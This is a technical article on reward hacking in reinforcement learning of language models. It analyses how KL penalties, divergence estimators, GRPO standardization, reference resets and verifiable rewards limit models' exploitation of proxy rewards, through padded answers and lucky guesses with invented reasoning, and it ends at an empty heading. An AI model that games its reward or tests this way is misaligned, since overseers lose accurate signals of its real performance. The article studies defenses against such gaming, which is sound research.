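# KL penalties, verifiable rewards and reward-model retraining as partial defenses against reward hacking

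## Reward hacking and the training loop in which it arises

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model after its initial training on text. They score the model's responses and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so the model can learn to raise the score without doing what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers commonly use three measures against it: a penalty for moving away from a reference model, rewards computed by a program that checks the answer, and repeated retraining of the model that produces the scores. Each measure reduces only some of the errors in the score.

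### The training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and first fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. They then build a source of scores. Reinforcement learning comes last and repeats four steps:

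1. The trainer draws a prompt from a dataset.
2. The model writes one or more responses, choosing each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities that it assigns.
3. A scoring procedure gives each complete response a single number, the reward.
4. An update changes the model's parameters so that responses with a high reward become more likely and responses with a low reward less likely.

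Researchers call the model in this loop the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training searches for the policy with the highest average reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts and $R$ is the reward. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed model that trainers compare with the one being trained, usually the policy from before reinforcement learning began. In this basic setup the model receives one reward for the whole response, however long, so a single number has to reflect everything the developers care about.

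Two algorithms for the update are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds a learned estimate of the expected reward, and it clips each update so that the probabilities change only a little. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no learned estimate. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*). For example, four responses with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0 get the values +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the update makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, regardless of why the first scored well.

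Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO limits each step relative to a recent copy of the policy, not the initial one. Many small steps can therefore still add up to a large change from the initial policy.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, often the fine-tuned model itself, and add a small output layer that produces one score, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and response together. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability of preference:

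$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the probability $P$ that a labeler prefers the first is 50 percent under the reward model. $P$ rises to 73 percent if the first response leads by one point and 88 percent if it leads by two. Training minimizes $-\ln P$ for the choices that labelers made. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below.

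The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result, and a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. The loss also includes only responses that someone has compared. If a response is unlike any in the comparison data, its score is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

A verifiable reward comes from a program, called the verifier, that compares a final answer with a known solution or runs submitted code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier.

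### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The score that training maximizes is a proxy reward, whether it comes from a reward model or a verifier. The true reward measures what the developers want and is usually not available during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two the proxy gap. In their account, reward hacking occurs when training systematically moves probability toward responses that raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

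Reward hacking commonly takes the form of longer answers. Li and colleagues trained two open Qwen3 models with GRPO against a publicly available reward model and tested them on two chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the 4-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The extra length was not needed for that gain, since the same model reached 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens when the reward was multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a response grows relative to the others in its group.

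On Arena-Hard-Auto, the smaller model improved too, from 66.6 to 85.8, after the same training that lowered its AlpacaEval score. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, so each is itself a proxy for what users want, and their conflicting results leave it unclear whether training made the smaller model worse.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the model must end up worse overall. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a strict definition, under which the optimized policy must earn less true reward than a base policy used for comparison. If AlpacaEval were the true reward and the untrained models the base policies, the smaller Qwen3 model would have met this definition. The larger one would not, since it gained 3.3 points, although its answers there more than doubled in length. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the larger model's growth in answer length as severe reward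 hacking. They follow a broader usage, in which reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward, whether or not the model ends up worse overall. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines hacking for single responses to programming tasks. A response counts as a hack when it scores above one threshold on the tests used in training and below another on a fuller test suite that training never uses.

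*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, and a constant proxy gives training nothing to learn from. The theorem does not establish whether a particular training run will find a policy that hacks the proxy. The paper also shows that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions exist when the set of policies is restricted, for example to a finite set.

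Overoptimization is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. A run can contain reward hacking without reaching that stage, as long as real improvements outweigh the harm. Gao and colleagues connect overoptimization with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They studied it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, which gave them a true reward they could measure throughout training. This true reward rose at first and later fell.

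### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Gao and colleagues plotted that rise and decline against the policy's distance from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy makes a response than the reference policy does, and averages this over the responses that the policy writes:

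$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that only two responses to a prompt exist, a short one and a long one, and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training raises the long response to 0.9 and lowers the short one to 0.1. The divergence is then

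$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats.}$$

Raising the short response's probability to 0.9 instead would give the same figure, because the formula has no term for quality. The figure does depend heavily on the starting probabilities. If the reference policy had given the long response a probability of only 0.01, the move to 0.9 would amount to 3.8 nats, about ten times as much. Gao and colleagues also examined a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, which draws $n$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This method has a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or about 6 nats for the best of 1,000.

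### Three sources of error in a reward

A proxy reward can differ from the true reward for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses that an earlier policy wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization pushes it toward kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, and how superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of those responses. A reward model can therefore be accurate on its training data and badly wrong on the responses the policy produces a few thousand updates later.

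Random noise in the scores would be a milder problem. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for both true reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal and the noise averages zero, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, only one point above average on true reward. Under their assumptions (a normally distributed true reward, and noise that is either normal or tightly bounded), more proxy reward still means more true reward on average. The decline they observed must have another cause, either noise that violates these assumptions or a proxy that stops tracking the true reward after enough optimization.

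A reward can measure something accurately and still omit part of the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives the example of a reward that checks only whether the final answer matches the solution, when the developers also want complete and sound reasoning. A correct derivation and a lucky guess with an invented justification then earn the same reward. In programming, the reward omits whatever the tests do not cover. Unlike errors on unfamiliar outputs, these omissions do not depend on how far the policy has moved from the initial model. If the initial model already guesses sometimes, its correct guesses earn too much reward from the first update.

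**Wrong labels.** People sometimes prefer the worse response, and a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce the mistake. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that both human raters and language models used as raters tend to favor longer responses, so comparison data from either source are likely to carry this bias. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, the loss is smallest when the longer answer scores $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41 points, higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove it.

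Wrong labels can also become more frequent as training proceeds. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which models trained with RLHF became more persuasive, and human evaluators accepted their incorrect answers more often.

A single behavior can have more than one of these causes. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvements over fine-tuned models. They traced the problem mainly to fragile reward models that easily pick up length biases from the comparison data. So the bias may start as a modest preference among the labelers, which the reward model then extrapolates to answers far longer than any they compared.

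The KL penalty targets errors on unfamiliar outputs. It subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the policy's divergence from the reference policy, which discourages the policy from leaving the range of responses on which the reward model is reliable. Retraining the reward model targets the same errors, but it lets the policy leave that range and collects new labels on its current outputs. Verifiable rewards target wrong labels. A program that compares a number with a known solution gives no bonus for length and has no learned scores to extrapolate. None of the three defenses mainly targets omissions. Retraining can correct an omission if the labelers notice what is missing, but switching to verifiable rewards can introduce new ones, because the reward then covers only what a program can check.

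## How a KL penalty holds the policy near its reference

With a KL penalty, the trainer no longer maximizes the average reward alone. For each prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset moving away from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that moves one nat further from the reference must gain at least 0.1 points of average reward, or the objective falls. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on this objective, as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes.

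### The best policy under the penalty

For a fixed reward, the objective has an exact solution. Leaving out the prompt to shorten the notation, both terms fit into one sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

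$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the relative frequency they had under the reference policy. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a coefficient of 0.05 is comparable across two experiments only if their rewards share a scale.

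*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the same result as a condition on single responses. At the optimum, the reward minus $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is equal for every response to a given prompt. A response that scores higher becomes more common until its penalty offsets its higher reward.

### How likely an exploit becomes

Suppose that one response fails at the task but scores 2 points more than every other response. The reference policy writes this exploit once in 10,000 attempts. Call its reference probability $p_0$, its probability at the optimum $p^*$ and its lead $\Delta$. All the other responses have the same score, so they act as a single alternative, and taking the ratio of the two probabilities removes $Z$:

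$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$ the last factor is $e^4$, or about 55, and the exploit's probability is about 0.5 percent. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 69 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$ almost every output is the exploit.

The exploit reaches one half when the right-hand side equals 1, which gives

$$\beta_{1/2} = \frac{\Delta}{\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} = \frac{2}{\ln 9{,}999} \approx 0.22$$

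Comparing the penalty with the exploit's gain gives the same number. A policy that always writes the exploit is $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.21$ nats from the reference policy, so at $\beta = 0.217$ its penalty is 2 points, equal to what the exploit gains.

If the reference policy already writes the exploit in 10 percent of its responses, the threshold rises to $2/\ln 9$, about 0.91.

| $\beta$ | Exploit's probability at the optimum, reference probability 1 in 10,000 | Exploit's probability at the optimum, reference probability 10% |
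|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | over 99.99% |

If a developer chose $\beta = 0.5$ because it suppresses the rare exploit, the policy would still use the common one in most of its answers. Padding and lucky guessing are likely to be common exploits, since models often do both before any reinforcement learning.

An exploit's rarity under the reference policy limits it only logarithmically. With a 2-point reward lead, an exploit 10,000 times rarer, at 1 in 100 million, still makes up half of the policy's outputs at $\beta = 0.11$. The reward lead has a proportional effect on this threshold. A 1-in-10,000 exploit that leads by 10 points reaches one half at $\beta = 1.09$, which matters for reward models that occasionally make very large errors.

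Raising $\beta$ suppresses rare good responses as well as rare exploits. With $\beta = 0.5$, a valid but unusual method of proof with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and a 2-point reward lead would also reach only about 0.5 percent.

The divergence can be small even when a rare response has become much more likely. At $\beta = 0.5$ the rare exploit is 54 times as common as under the reference policy, yet the divergence is only 0.016 nats, because the exploit is still a small share of all responses. A developer who monitors only the divergence could easily miss the increase.

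### From whole responses to tokens

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so trainers estimate the divergence from responses the policy generates. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is a sum with one term per token. To compute these terms, the trainer runs the reference model over each sampled response and compares the probability it gives each token with the policy's.

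Small shifts in token probability add up over a long response. If the policy makes each of 300 tokens just 2 percent more likely than the reference does, the log-ratios sum to 5.9, and the whole response is about 380 times as likely as under the reference. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for that response is 0.3 points.

In PPO the usual method is to put the penalty into the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write the adjusted reward for token $t$ as

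$$r'_t = r_t - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. In GRPO's original form, the trainer leaves the reward alone and adds the penalty as a separate term in the loss, the function whose derivatives determine the update.

Both placements aim at the same objective, but they can produce different updates. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule for differentiating an average when the parameters $\theta$ affect both the sampling probabilities and the quantity $f$ that the trainer averages:

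$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla_\theta f(y)]$$

The first term comes from changing how often the policy writes each response, and the second from changing the value of $f$ for a given response. When the penalty is part of the reward, the trainer treats it as a constant, and the update contains only the first term. When the penalty is part of the loss, the trainer differentiates it on responses already sampled, and the update contains only the second. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) makes the same point about loss terms, noting that averaging the gradients does not give the gradient of the average when the policy being trained also generates the samples. Whether the missing term matters depends on the formula that the trainer uses to estimate the divergence.

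### Three estimators of the divergence

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three formulas that practitioners now call k1, k2 and k3. Each gives a number for one sampled response or token:

$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

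According to Yao and colleagues, OpenAI used k1 for InstructGPT and DeepSeek used k3 for DeepSeekMath, the model with which it introduced GRPO.

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because the extra part averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1\right] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - 1 = 0$$

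In the earlier example, the policy's probability for the long response rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the divergence was 0.37 nats. The estimators give these values:

| Estimator | Long response | Short response | Average over the policy's samples | Average gradient when the trainer differentiates it in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | zero |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | that of KL(policy ‖ reference) |
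| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | that of KL(reference ‖ policy) |

A single k1 value can be negative even though the divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reports that the simple sampled estimate is also very noisy. The noise is largest relative to the divergence when the policy has barely moved. If the probability of the long response has risen only from 0.5 to 0.55, the true divergence is 0.005 nats. A k1 sample is then either 0.095 or −0.105, while a k3 sample is 0.0044 or 0.0058. Once the probability reaches 0.9, k3 is at least as noisy as k1.

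### Why k3 in the loss penalizes the reversed divergence

These properties make k3 a good gauge of distance. They do not make it a good loss term, because an update depends on derivatives. The reference policy is fixed, so differentiating k3 gives

$$\nabla_\theta k_3 = \left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi$$

Averaging over the policy's own samples multiplies each response's contribution by $\pi(y)$:

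$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla_\theta k_3] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y) - \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y)$$

The first sum equals $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi(y)$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is the gradient of

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

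KL(reference ‖ policy) swaps the two arguments of KL(policy ‖ reference), so it averages over what the reference policy would write. According to Yao and colleagues, KL(policy ‖ reference) in practice discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference, whereas KL(reference ‖ policy) discourages giving too little probability to responses that the reference supports.

Reversing the divergence makes a large difference for a rare exploit. If the reference policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses and the trained policy writes it 69 percent of the time, the intended divergence is 5.7 nats. The reversed divergence is only 1.2 nats, because it averages over the reference policy's responses, which almost never contain the exploit.

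The reversed penalty also has a different optimum. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives it as

$$\tilde\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit with a 2-point lead and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 would reach about 75 percent, against 0.5 percent under the intended penalty. The exploit with a reference probability of 10 percent would reach 78 percent, slightly less than the 86 percent it has under the intended penalty. The reversed penalty thus removes most of the protection against rare exploits that the closed-form solution promises.

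This calculation treats the response as a single choice, so it fits an exploit that depends on one token. It also describes the eventual result of the average update, but a policy that writes the exploit once in 10,000 attempts may not sample it for a long time.

The general rule for differentiating an average also explains the other estimators. For k1 the second term is zero, so k1 gives the right gradient when placed in the reward but no penalty on average when placed in the loss. For k3 both terms matter, and each placement drops one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares k1 and k3 in both places and finds that only k1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient. The derivative of k2 has the right average even though k2 itself does not.

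Simple changes can correct the gradient of a KL loss term. Yao and colleagues describe one in the open-source training library verl, which reports the value of k3 but uses the derivative of k2. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so the value does not change, but differentiating the product restores the missing gradient term.

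All of this assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Trainers often make several updates on one batch, and after the first, the samples are slightly out of date. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the result estimates neither divergence when the tokens come from any other source. Zhang and colleagues show that each k3 term must then be multiplied by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and that GRPO omits this weight.

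### The penalty inside GRPO

Putting k1 in the reward works if the algorithm uses the penalized reward unchanged. But GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, which distorts the penalty.

If four correct answers have equal rewards and penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, subtracting the penalties and then standardizing gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Standardizing rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 gives the same values. The size of $\beta$ has no effect here, so a trivial difference in divergence produces a full-strength update. Yao and colleagues subtracted the penalty before standardizing on three Qwen3 models, and training collapsed on all of them.

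The usual loss term avoids that problem, but it differentiates each token's penalty separately. It therefore omits the effect that an early token has on later penalties by changing what the policy writes afterward, even when every sample is current. Yao and colleagues instead compute GRPO's standardized value from the original reward and then subtract, for each token, $\beta$ times the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the response.

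They tested the change on mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With their largest model, the change beat the usual loss term on all six benchmarks, scoring 96.1 percent against 90.2 percent on MATH500, for example. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse on four of the six. The tests measured only mathematical performance, so they do not establish that the corrected penalty prevents more reward hacking.

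Because of standardization, the closed-form optimum also describes GRPO only loosely. For a reward of 0 or 1, Yao and colleagues show that the average GRPO update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of earning the reward on that prompt. The slope of this function is 2 when $p$ is one half and about 10 when $p$ is 1 percent. Against the same penalty, the reward therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt where the policy succeeds 1 percent of the time as on one where it succeeds half the time. If the rare success is an exploit, the effective $\beta$ on that prompt is correspondingly lower.

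### Aiming at a distance instead of fixing $\beta$

A suitable $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards and on how easily the policy can raise them, and developers seldom know either in advance. An alternative is to choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training. After each batch the controller compares the measured divergence with the target. A typical rule is

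$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + 0.1 \cdot \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)\right)$$

where clip cuts off values outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the policy is too far away, $\beta$ rises, and if it is closer than the target, $\beta$ falls. No single adjustment exceeds 2 percent, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 batches. The slow pace keeps noise in the measured divergence from shaking the coefficient, but a policy that finds an exploit suddenly can overshoot the target for some time.

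The controller makes training less sensitive to the reward's scale. If all rewards double, a fixed $\beta$ lets the policy move further, whereas the controller raises $\beta$ until the distance is back on target. The controller measures only how far the policy has moved, so it can't distinguish real improvement from reward hacking. With a target of one nat, the 1-in-10,000 exploit would settle at 16 percent and the 10 percent exploit at 69 percent, if nothing else about the policy changed.

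### The separate limit on each update

Unlike a KL penalty, the clipping in PPO and GRPO limits only how much the policy changes on one batch. During the update, the trainer divides each token's new probability by its probability when the batch was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a fixed range in the direction the reward favors, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with both clipping and a KL penalty. The clipping range was 0.8 to 1.4, and the KL coefficient against the reference policy was 0.0001. If an exploit depends on a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each batch makes that token 1.4 times as likely, its probability passes 50 percent after 26 batches, though every update stays within the clipping range. A KL penalty against a fixed reference policy would grow throughout.

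But at a coefficient of 0.0001, that penalty is tiny. Under the objective above, a policy that always wrote the 1-in-10,000 exploit would lose less than 0.001 points. NVIDIA's team used the penalty for other purposes, mainly to stabilize training and keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform.

### Moving the reference

A fixed reference policy can stall a long training run. In *Scaling Up RL*, the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on, so the policy hardly changed. NVIDIA's team responded by replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and continuing training. They did this when validation scores stalled or fell sharply, and also cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reset the reference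 on a schedule instead, usually every 200 gradient steps.

Immediately after a reset the divergence from the reference is zero, and the policy can move again at no initial cost. Ackermann and colleagues derive how much this loosens the penalty. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial policy, and suppose that the reward stays fixed and that each stage of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. Leaving out the normalizing constants,

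$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_i \propto \pi_0\, e^{ir/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{r/(\beta/i)}$$

This is the optimum of a single run against the initial policy with the coefficient $\beta/i$. Here $i$ is the stage number, which Ackermann and colleagues count from one. A run with $k$ resets after its first stage has $k+1$ stages, so its coefficient is $\beta/(k+1)$. If the reward changes between stages, the exponent contains the sum of the stages' rewards.

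With resets at $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the rare exploit rises from 0.5 percent after the first stage to 23 percent after the second and 94 percent after the third. The displayed divergence shows little of this change because it measures only the distance from the current reference. At the end of the third stage the policy is 1.2 nats from that reference but 8.5 nats from the initial policy, so a developer who uses resets also has to measure the distance from the initial policy.

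Resetting the reference to the current policy after every batch would turn the KL penalty into another limit on the size of each update. With longer stages, the penalty restrains the policy across several batches before the next reset.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a smaller $\beta$ could replace the resets. They compared $\beta = 0.3$ with resets to $\beta = 0.06$ without, which in theory have the same optimum after five stages. At about that point the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward model scored the policy with resets higher. In practice, stages end before the policy reaches the optimum, and the policy's route affects which responses it learns. They suggest that each new reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model was still fairly accurate after the previous stage, which a smaller $\beta$ against the original reference does not do.

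## What experiments with the KL penalty have found

The closed-form solution describes the policy that training would reach at the optimum, but it doesn't show whether a penalized policy earns more true reward than one trained without the penalty. Researchers can test that only where they can measure the true reward.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues built such a setting in 2022 from models of the GPT-3 family. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response was labeled as preferred. They produced 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, set 10 percent aside for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The labels contain no human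 mistakes, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

Two formulas fit the gold score well, one for best-of-$n$ sampling and one for reinforcement learning. Both use the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

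$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which each curve peaks:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

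$$\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the divergence at its own peak.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the location of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha/\beta = 3$, the peak is at $e^4$, or about 55 nats. If $\beta$ were 10 percent smaller, the peak would be at about 106 nats. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ shrinks as the proxy reward model grows while $\alpha$ stays nearly constant, so a larger reward model gives a higher peak at a larger KL divergence. A developer who reuses a KL target from a run with a different reward model could therefore miss the peak by a wide margin.

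Gao and colleagues found the formulas empirically, by trying several forms. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training.

The divergence at the peak also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Policy size mattered much less, since a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

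### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Those runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size and varied the KL coefficient. The gold score at any given divergence was the same whatever the coefficient. A larger coefficient only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. An unpenalized run had about the same gold score when it reached that divergence, so stopping it there would have worked as well as the penalty.

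At the same divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but no measurably higher gold scores, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. The closed-form solution may explain this, since the optimal penalized policy has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. That optimality applies only to the proxy reward, so it doesn't imply a higher gold score.

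A KL penalty that is only equivalent to early stopping still has some practical value, because it can hold the policy near the peak of true reward without anyone halting the run. But choosing the coefficient, like choosing when to stop, requires measuring true reward at several KL distances from the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy as it moves away from its starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

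The same rise and fall appears with newer models. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without an explicit KL penalty and averaged five runs per method. With PPO, the gold reward peaked 1.20 points above its starting value at a KL divergence of 27 nats, and with GRPO it peaked 1.27 points above it at 39 nats. The KL divergence at the peak was more than 40 percent higher with GRPO, even with the same policy and reward model.

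Their own method adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy still rarely writes, to hedge against errors in the reward model. It reached 1.43 points at 32 nats, more than GRPO achieved at any distance. The gold reward available at a given divergence is therefore not fixed, although the KL penalty failed to raise it in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In the same comparison, BSPO, which discourages responses unlike those in the training data, peaked at 0.96 points, below both unpenalized baselines.

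### Gradient regularization as a point of comparison

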